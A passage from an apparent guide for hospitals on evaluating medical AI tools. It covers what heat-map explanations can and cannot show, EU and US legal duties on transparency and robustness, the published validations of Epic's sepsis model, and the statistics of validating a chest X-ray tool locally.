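Suppose two models score an image by its contrast, x. The first computes x and the second x + 10(x − 1)². At x = 1, both scores equal 1 and rise at the same rate, so an explanation based on that rate would be the same for both models. At x = 2, which a new scanner might produce, the first score is 2 and the second is 12.

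The difficulty remains even when the explanation gives a sound medical reason. Suppose the X-ray tool detects collapsed lungs by the thin line at the lung's edge, as a radiologist would. A new scanner's software smooths fine lines, and the line disappears in 28 of every 100 collapses. The tool misses those 28, so its sensitivity falls to 72%, even though every explanation of its correct alerts is true. The hospital can't calculate that figure from the explanations, because they don't show how often each kind of image occurs or what the correct diagnoses were.

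A readable model has one advantage, because the hospital can use its formula to work out the sepsis score for any possible patient. But the hospital can't tell from the formula how many of its septic patients have no fever.

The choice of cases can further limit what clinicians learn from heat maps. If a tool displays heat maps only with its alerts, clinicians never see one for a collapsed lung that the tool missed. Published reviews can have a similar gap. Clinicians who examined 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, found that 93 focused at least partly on the lungs or chest and that 9 visibly highlighted an artefact. All 100 came from images that the model had classified correctly, so the review provides no information about the model's errors.

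### What a heat map could tell the buyer of the X-ray tool

The vendor might send heat maps for the 138 collapsed lungs that its tool found among the 150 in its study, and the hospital's radiologist might notice that many of the maps highlight a chest drain. That would justify asking the vendor to count the cases with and without a drain. It wouldn't prove that the tool depends on drains, because the drain often lies next to the collapse and each cell of the map is large.

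Suppose 90 of the 150 patients had a drain, and the tool detected the collapsed lung in 89 of them, or 99%. Among the 60 patients without a drain, it detected 49, or 82%, with a confidence interval from about 70% to 89%. Most patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so only the second figure matters in the emergency department, and it doesn't establish the 85% minimum. The vendor could then digitally erase the drains and run the tool again, and compare the results with those from erasing random patches of the same size. If the tool misses many more collapses when the drains are erased than when random patches are, it was using the drains.

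The radiologist might see other things on the maps, and most of them suggest a particular test.

| Observation | Test to request |
|---|---|
| Heat on a chest drain | Sensitivity for collapses without a drain, and results after erasing the drain |
| Heat on a left-right marker or the edge of the image | Results after swapping markers or cropping edges |
| Heat in different places on one scanner model | Sensitivity and specificity on that model, with at least 100 confirmed collapses |
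| Different maps of the same X-rays after a software update | A repeat of the validation study on the new version |
| Heat on the correct part of the lung | The tests that the hospital would have required anyway |

The last row matters most in a negotiation, because a vendor is likely to present good-looking maps as a reason not to provide separate results for each scanner. The radiologist may never see a suspicious map even if the tool has a serious fault, so the hospital should ask for the same number of confirmed cases however reassuring the maps are.

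Before anyone reviews the maps, the vendor should name the method that produced them and report whether they changed when it randomized the model's weights, as in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The hospital should also request maps for the 12 collapses the tool missed and for a sample of its false alarms. Grad-CAM can produce a map for a diagnosis even when the score was too low to trigger an alert. If most of the 12 missed patients had no drain, or were imaged on the same scanner model, the radiologist will know which cases to collect first.

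## What the law requires by way of explanation

A vendor may also offer heat maps as a sign that its tool complies with the law. European and American rules impose several duties that people group together as "transparency" or "explainability", but most have little to do with heat maps. Four are worth separating because they differ in who owes them and who benefits.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who benefits | What it means for the X-ray tool |
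|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users how to interpret the system | Manufacturer | Hospital staff | Instructions that explain what an alert means, on which machines, and how often it is wrong |
| Enabling human oversight | Manufacturer (design) and hospital (staffing) | Patients, through the staff | A way to dismiss an alert or stop the tool, and a trained person with the authority to do so |
| Explaining a decision | Hospital | The individual patient | An account of the tool's part in the decision and the main reasons for it |
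| Proving robustness | Manufacturer | Regulators and notified bodies | Test results for each scanner model against limits set in advance |

### What the AI Act requires of manufacturers and hospitals

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. It calls the manufacturer the provider and the hospital the deployer. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the combined text.

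Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. In the instructions for use, the manufacturer must state the accuracy and robustness that it tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. When appropriate, it must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. If the X-ray tool's manufacturer knows that sensitivity drops to 72% on one scanner model, it must disclose that in the instructions, and a general reference to "all major scanners" would not be enough.

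This article does not require heat maps. The instructions must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a manufacturer whose tool draws no heat maps has nothing to describe.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The manufacturer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, but it doesn't require them.

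Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night-shift nurse who sees the X-ray tool's alerts but isn't allowed to overrule them would not qualify. The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. As far as it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. The hospital decides which scanners send images to the tool, so it would struggle to justify connecting a model that the instructions don't list. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the authorities and the manufacturer or distributor.

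Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to "an appropriate level", and must stay that way for as long as they are in use. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in the environment where they operate. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must also guard against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act does not put a number on "appropriate", but Article 9 requires manufacturers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. A manufacturer therefore can't lawfully choose the X-ray tool's acceptance limit after seeing the results.

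A hospital will not automatically see the dated and signed test reports, which belong in the technical documentation that the manufacturer prepares for authorities and notified bodies. A notified body can examine the test data, demand further tests or run its own. The hospital is entitled to the instructions for use but needs a contract term to obtain the full reports.

### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

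Summaries of the AI Act often promise patients an explanation of any medical decision that involves AI. Article 86 is much narrower than that. A patient can demand an explanation from the hospital only if all of these conditions hold:

- The hospital took a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is high-risk and appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, outside the entry on critical infrastructure.
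- The decision has legal effects or affects the patient to a similarly significant degree.
- The patient considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

Most medical AI does not meet the Annex III condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk either because it appears in Annex III or because it is, or helps keep safe, a product that falls under a law in Annex I and needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main law on devices. In *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, says the second route covers roughly Class IIa devices and above,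 and gives scan-reading software as an example.

The X-ray tool is therefore high-risk under Annex I, and its manufacturer will have to meet the requirements in Articles 13 to 15. But a patient whose collapsed lung the tool missed could not rely on Article 86, however serious the harm.

Emergency triage is the clearest exception, because Annex III lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the Commission's draft gives the example of a system that prioritises emergency department patients without any clinical assessment, and excludes tools that only manage appointments.

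The X-ray tool may or may not count as triage. If it only marks images that a radiologist reads in the usual order, it isn't triaging anyone. If it moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the emergency department's list, the vendor could argue that it sorts images and not patients, but it still affects which patient gets a diagnosis first. The vendor's marketing may settle the question, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional and sales materials. A brochure that advertises "faster triage of emergency patients" would make the vendor's argument difficult.

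A triage tool that is also a medical device seems to remain under Annex III even if it falls under Annex I, so the patient's right to an explanation should still apply. The draft states, in a passage that Eglovitch quotes, that such tools "will be classified as high-risk" under Annex I if they meet the conditions. Read alone, that could suggest that Annex I replaces Annex III, but Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes at once, and the Act supports this reading. Article 43 expressly covers systems that fall under both annexes and requires their makers to follow the assessment procedure in device law, which would make little sense if a system could belong to only one annex.

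The draft guidelines could also extend the right to an explanation to some tools other than triage systems. Annex III includes systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics inferred from biometric data. The Commission's draft counts heartbeats, walking patterns and electrocardiograms as biometric data, and health as a sensitive characteristic. It gives the example of a system that infers the stage of a disease from a patient's gait. On that reasoning, a patient might be entitled to an explanation of a decision based on an AI reading of an electrocardiogram, but not of one based on a chest X-ray. That difference is hard to justify medically. Chest X-rays also record physical characteristics, so they could end up being covered too, which would be worse for manufacturers. The draft is not binding, and a hospital should not base policy on this part of it until the Commission publishes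 a final version.

Annex III also lists systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess a person's eligibility for public services, including healthcare. The European Commission gives the example of a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening. A system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside this entry, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

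Where Article 86 applies, the patient can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The hospital does not have to explain the model's inner workings. It could tell a patient that the tool raised no alert on her X-ray, that this placed her behind nine other patients, and that a nurse confirmed the order after checking her breathing. For an Annex III tool, the hospital must also inform patients that it is using AI to make or help make decisions about them. Public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it.

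### When the AI Act's duties begin

The original Act would have applied most high-risk duties from August 2026 and the duties for regulated products from a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment of July 2026, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including Article 86 |
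| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for deciding which duties it will limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

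The European Union delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 6 to 27. The delay therefore covers all the duties in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26. The amendment didn't change the date for Article 86, which is in a later chapter. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that obligations the amendment doesn't address keep their original dates.

The right to an explanation has formally existed since August 2026, but a patient would have trouble using it before December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are among those that lawmakers delayed. The hospital therefore has the better argument for refusing a request, because the list in Annex III can't make a system high-risk without the article that gives it legal effect. A patient's lawyer could reply that Article 86 refers only to systems "listed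 in Annex III" and that the list already exists. Even so, a hospital that already uses a triage tool would lose little by answering requests for explanations now.

A triage tool that is also a device has two possible starting dates, eight months apart. The amendment doesn't state which one applies, so the tool's manufacturer should plan for the earlier date, December 2027.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) confirms that the date of the first unit's sale determines whether the exemption applies.

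The exemption could matter more to hospitals than the delay. If the vendor first sells version 4.2 of the X-ray tool in 2027, a private hospital that buys the same version in 2031 could receive a tool that no notified body has checked against Article 15. The exemption also gives the vendor a reason not to change the design. If the tool performs badly on a new scanner, retraining the model might count as a significant change and make the whole Act apply, while adding a warning to the instructions probably would not. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which means roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Whether a software update fits that definition is often open to argument.

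The exemption ends in 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, but the Act does not define "public authority", and whether a publicly owned hospital counts as one may depend on national law. Any hospital can ask the vendor to state in writing when it first sold the model in the EU, whether it considers the model exempt, and which updates would end the exemption. It can also require by contract the test results that Article 15 would have required.

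### How medical device law fits in

The MDR already applies to the X-ray tool, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. It requires manufacturers to validate their software and design it for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. The instructions must cover performance and limitations. The MDR also prohibits labels, instructions and advertising that mislead users about a device's performance, for example by claiming properties it doesn't have. A brochure that promises 92% sensitivity "across all major scanners" without results for each scanner may breach that rule, years before Article 15 takes effect.

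Manufacturers lobbied to have the AI Act's requirements handled entirely within device law. The European Parliament proposed this for medical devices, but it was rejected in the final amendment, as Taylor Wessing reports. Both sets of rules will therefore apply. The MDCG (2025), a group of national device authorities that advises on the MDR, had already said that they apply simultaneously and complement each other.

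The industry did get a way to reduce duplication. The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for particular products if device law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. That range includes Articles 13, 14 and 15 but not Article 26, so the Commission could use this power to relieve the X-ray tool's manufacturer of a duty, but not to relieve the hospital.

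A larger change may follow from the revision of the MDR that the Commission proposed in December 2025, which would make device law the main rulebook for medical AI and leave the AI Act only a limited role. Lölfing compares this with the EU's treatment of AI in cars and machinery. For machinery, the July amendment disapplied most of the AI Act directly and required the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into machinery law. If lawmakers do the same for medical devices, the robustness duty for the X-ray tool would come from rules under the MDR, and the hospital's duties under Article 26 would disappear unless lawmakers restated them elsewhere. Osborne Clarke points out that the revision could also change which software needs a notified body. Since a device is high-risk through Annex I only if it needs an independent assessment, moving it to a lower device class could remove it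 from the high-risk category.

Lölfing advises manufacturers to document robustness, data governance and human oversight in the device file they already keep. This also helps hospitals, because a vendor that needs much of the same evidence for its current CE mark cannot reasonably refuse to discuss robustness before 2028.

### Data protection law and the doctor's part in the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives some patients a right to an explanation, depending on how much of the decision a machine made.

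Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent. A fully automated decision can use health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

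The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. She asked the credit agency how it had assessed her. The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

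That approach works for a readable sepsis score, because a hospital could tell a patient that the score would have been two points lower without the fever. It works poorly for an X-ray model, because nobody can describe in words which change to millions of pixels would have produced a different answer. The hospital could still explain what kind of image the tool examined, what its score meant, what the threshold was, and what happened as a result.

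The agency had also relied on trade secrets, but the Court held that a company can't simply refuse on that ground. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A hospital answers to the patient while the vendor holds the information, so the purchase contract should require the vendor to help with such requests.

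If a radiologist reads every X-ray and makes the diagnosis, the decision isn't solely automated, and Article 22 doesn't apply. But for the doctor's involvement to count, European data protection authorities expect the doctor to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The Court of Justice similarly held in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A hospital where radiologists approve whatever the tool suggests could face the same argument.

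The hospital's records can show how its doctors respond to the tool. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, 980 of the tool's 1,164 alerts were false. Radiologists who examined each image properly would overrule most of them. If the records show that they accepted 1,100 alerts, their involvement was probably a formality, and hundreds of patients received a wrong diagnosis. It is harder to tell from the records whether radiologists examined the unflagged images properly. The tool misses only 16 collapsed lungs among those 8,836 images, so even a careful radiologist will almost always agree with it.

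The order in which radiologists read images is a less obvious case. A doctor eventually sees every X-ray, but the order may take effect without anyone reviewing it. A five-minute delay would hardly count as a significant effect on a patient, but a delay of several hours might if the patient has an undetected collapsed lung. A hospital can reduce this risk by setting a maximum waiting time for unflagged images.

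In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a separate package on data law, so hospitals should check the current text before writing a policy on automated decisions.

### The American exemption for software that doctors can check

United States law gives patients no general right to an explanation of an AI-assisted decision. However, a manufacturer may avoid device regulation altogether if doctors can check the software's reasoning.

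To qualify for the 2016 exemption, decision-support software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

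The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose and intended patients, the inputs, the logic and data behind the algorithm, and the validation results. The software should also show the doctor relevant gaps, such as missing data for the patient. Software used for urgent decisions is less likely to meet this criterion, because a doctor who must act within minutes has little time for review.

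The guidance is final and replaces a stricter 2022 version. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Unlike the guidance, the four criteria are binding because they are part of the statute.

The X-ray tool fails the first criterion, so it does not qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are. A vendor that says its heat maps meet the FDA's "explainability requirement" misunderstands or is misrepresenting the fourth criterion.

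The fourth criterion can favor a readmission score that is easy to explain over one that is better tested. Suppose one vendor sells a points score that any doctor can work through by hand, but that has been tested on only 60 patients at one hospital. Another sells a complex model with excellent results at 20 hospitals but no usable account of its reasoning. The points score may qualify for the exemption and reach hospitals without any FDA review, while the complex model is probably a device. The FDA wants exempt software to disclose its validation results, but it doesn't check before sale whether those results are good. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore ask for more robustness evidence than it would from the maker of a cleared device.

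### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

American hospitals have their own duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers everything from paper flowcharts to AI. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

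In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protections for gender identity, but the duty to examine decision tools remains in force for the other characteristics.

The duty to identify and reduce risks covers the X-ray tool if it reads the patient's age or sex from the image file, but may not if it receives only pixels. The general ban on discrimination applies in either case. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray alone, so a tool that receives only pixels could still produce unequal results for men and women. Equipment can also produce unequal results. If the scanner model with 72% sensitivity is in a clinic that mostly serves older patients, its weakness will affect older patients more than younger ones.

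The rule does not require the hospital to explain anything to a patient. Overall robustness would not satisfy the rule. A tool with 92% sensitivity across 150 patients could still miss six of the 20 who were over 80, so the hospital needs results for each group. When judging whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, the government can consider the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what information the developer supplied, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. Once the federal model cards are no longer compulsory, a hospital should keep its own record of what it asked the vendor and what it received.

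### The X-ray tool under each set of rules

How the hospital uses the tool determines which patients can demand an explanation. The table shows the legal position in the EU once the high-risk rules apply.

| How the hospital uses the tool | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 |
|---|---|---|
| It marks images, and a radiologist reads each one in the usual order | No right, because the tool is high-risk only through Annex I | No right to the logic involved if the radiologist really decides |
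| It decides which emergency X-rays the radiologist reads first | Probably a right, if the tool counts as patient triage | Possibly a right, if nobody reviews the order and the delay is serious |
| It clears normal X-rays without a doctor | No right, unless it also triages emergency patients | Probably a right, and the hospital needs explicit consent or a specific law |

The manufacturer's duties under Articles 13 to 15 and the hospital's under Article 26 apply to all three uses. A hospital takes on more duties if it uses the tool beyond the manufacturer's stated purpose. For example, if the vendor sells the tool only for marking images and the hospital lets it clear X-rays, the hospital may have made a substantial modification. The hospital could then count as the provider under the Act and have to prove robustness itself. In the United States, the tool is a device and the discrimination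 rule applies in all three cases.

None of these rules lets a vendor substitute one kind of evidence for the other. Suppose the vendor delivers results for all six scanner models, each with 100 confirmed collapses and each above the agreed minimum. Those results would be strong evidence for Article 15 and would supply the performance figures for the instructions. Staff would still need guidance on borderline scores and a way to stop the tool, as Articles 13 and 14 require. A patient who asked why she had waited four hours would learn nothing from the results about her own case. If the product were a readmission score, it would still fail the FDA's fourth criterion, because the results would not let a doctor review the basis for a recommendation.

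Suppose the vendor supplies clear instructions, a stop button, a faithful heat map for every image and a well-written template for letters to patients, but has never tested the tool on the fifth scanner model, where sensitivity is 72%. If the tool missed a patient's collapsed lung on that machine, she could receive an accurate letter explaining that the tool raised no alert, that her X-ray therefore went to the back of the queue, and that a doctor found the collapse four hours later. The letter could fully satisfy Article 86 even though the vendor has no evidence that the tool meets Article 15 on that scanner.

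## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can run its own test on the fifth scanner model instead of waiting for the vendor. Researchers call this local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients, equipment and workflow. It is easy to get wrong, as the history of a widely used sepsis model illustrates.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the leading electronic record software in American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had evaluated it adequately.

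*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model's AUROC was 0.63. When set to alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis. In 183 of those, the patient had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment was late.

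In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Its inputs even included antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but Epic's figure didn't measure whether the model detects sepsis before the staff do, which is what a hospital would want to know.

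Elsewhere, published tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health found an average AUROC of 0.65. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the studies mostly concerned its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate locally.

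Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees and is designed to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a research definition. Hospitals can each retrain it on their own past patients. Epic put its AUROC at 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for that range. They measured the model's performance on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using the scores it produced in live use.

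| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that finds 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that are correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of its alerts were correct. This time, Epic's stated range was also about right, or even understated the new version's performance.

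A hospital that relied on the published AUROC could still have been badly misled. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have found far fewer than 60% of its septic patients. The two hospitals that provide only specialist, high-complexity care had the lowest AUROCs, perhaps because sepsis that begins during a long stay is harder to predict than sepsis present on arrival.

The last row needs explaining. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the analysis excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. They made up almost a third of all septic patients at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. Doctors had probably noticed many of these patients already, since the sepsis definition requires a culture and antibiotics, but a hospital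 should know whether a reported sensitivity includes them.

### Fixing the claim and the pass mark

The hospital should write down what it is testing and what would count as a pass before it looks at any results. For the X-ray tool, it can take the conditions and minimums from the earlier five-part claim, and test the brochure's claim of 92% sensitivity under the same conditions.

The hospital also has to decide what to count. A patient with a collapsed lung may have ten X-rays in a week, most of them showing a chest drain, and a tool that finds the collapse on all ten has succeeded with only one patient. Counting only the first image for each patient avoids counting the same patient repeatedly. The choice of what to count makes a large difference for sepsis. When Wong and colleagues judged a sepsis model once per encounter at Michigan, its AUROC was 0.82 and 13% of alerts were correct. When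 they asked whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUROC was 0.75 and only 2% of scores above the threshold were correct.

A sensible pass rule for the X-ray tool's sensitivity uses the 95% confidence interval:

- If the lower end is at least 85%, the tool meets the hospital's minimum.
- If the upper end is below 92%, the vendor's claim does not hold at this hospital.
- If neither is true, the hospital needs more cases.

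A very large test could produce the first two results together. For example, a tool with a true sensitivity of 88% would be good enough to use but worse than advertised, so the hospital would have a reason to negotiate the price.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the tool finds 84 of 100 collapsed lungs. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples and for shares close to 100%, gives the interval as

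(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share found (0.84), n is the number of confirmed cases (100), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The top line comes to 0.859 plus or minus 0.074, and the bottom line to 1.038. The interval therefore runs from about 76% to 90%. It excludes 92%, so the vendor's claim is wrong for these patients. It does not exclude 85%, so the tool could still meet the hospital's minimum. (Under the contract terms suggested earlier, 84 out of 100 on one scanner model would trigger a fee reduction all the same.)

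If the tool finds 21 of 25 collapsed lungs, the share is again 84%, but the interval runs from about 65% to 94%. A vendor could correctly describe this result as "consistent with our published performance", but it is also consistent with a tool that misses a third of collapses.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p plus or minus z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for perfect or near-perfect results, which are the ones vendors would like to report. If the tool finds 25 of 25 cases, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 87% to 100%.

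At a prevalence of 2%, a hospital that takes 5,000 X-rays a year on one scanner model would have 25 cases of collapsed lung after three months and 100 after a year. Even with 100 cases, a good tool may fail the test. The lower end of the interval reaches 85% only if the tool finds at least 92 of them, and a tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 92% will do that about 59% of the time. With 200 cases, it needs to find at least 180 and will succeed about 88% of the time. The hospital should set the maximum number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the tool passes makes a poor tool more likely to pass by chance.

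Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity because patients without a collapse are plentiful. If the tool leaves 4,410 of 4,900 such patients unflagged, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 89.1% to 90.8%.

Passing every test doesn't prove that a tool is safe. By the rule of three, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run with no failures is about 3 divided by the number of tests. For 300 independent tests, that rate is about 1%, because a tool that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

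Of the 10,000 X-rays in the earlier example, the tool left 8,836 unflagged. Suppose a radiologist rereads 300 of those and finds no collapsed lung. By the rule of three, up to one per cent of the unflagged images, or about 88, could still show a collapse that the tool missed. Since the tool found 184, its sensitivity could be as low as 68%.

The tests must also be independent. Three hundred images of 60 patients provide much less evidence than 300 images of 300 patients. The typical Michigan patient received 93 sepsis scores during one encounter, so a vendor that quotes millions of predictions may have tested its model on only a few thousand people.

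### Choosing the cases and settling the diagnoses

Test cases should be recent, because scanner software and admission policies change, and the vendor should not have used them before. The surest way to meet both conditions is to use X-rays taken after the vendor froze version 4.2, since they cannot have been in its training data. The hospital should include every eligible patient from a stated period rather than cases that colleagues remember, which tend to be unusual. It will need contractual permission to test, and should run the tool inside its own systems so that the images don't reach the vendor.

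Someone then has to establish which patients really had a collapsed lung. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists the main options for diagnostic tools: agreement among several experts, additional tests, and what later happened to the patient. For the X-ray tool, these could be a panel of radiologists, a CT scan, and a chest drain or a follow-up X-ray. None is enough alone. CT confirms a collapse reliably, but patients who get a CT scan differ from those who don't. A small collapse can also heal without leaving a trace in the record.

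The easiest method is to search the original radiology reports for the word "pneumothorax" and add any collapses found when someone checks the tool's alerts. This method overstates the share of collapses that the tool finds. Suppose there are 100 collapsed lungs, the tool finds 84, and the original radiologists reported 11 of the 16 it missed. The other five appear in neither source, so they are not counted. The tool appears to have found 84 of 95, or 88%, with an interval from 80% to 93%. That interval includes the claimed 92%, but it would not if the five missing patients were counted.

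To avoid this, two radiologists who can't see the tool's output should reread a random sample of the images that neither the reports nor the tool flagged. The hospital can then estimate how many collapses the reports and the tool both missed, though the rule of three implies that the sample must be large.

The choice of reference standard can change a result more than the product does. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston. They judged the same scores by three established definitions of sepsis.

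| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Correct alerts at each definition's best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor could defend choosing either SEP-1 for its AUROC or Sepsis-3 for its share of correct alerts. A hospital should pick the definition that fits its purpose before it sees the scores. It should also check that its computer queries apply the definition correctly. Dutta and colleagues did this by reading 35 randomly chosen patient records, a small sample but more than vendors usually report in their brochures.

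### Testing each scanner and patient group

A model's overall AUROC can be high because the test included many easy patients. In the Boston study, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Much of the overall figure comes from giving these patients low scores. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the ones a doctor would worry about, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

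The hospital should split the X-ray tool's results by the same groups it asks the vendor to report, and by whether a chest drain was already in place. Each group needs enough cases of its own, and 100 collapsed lungs spread over six scanner models average only about 17 per model.

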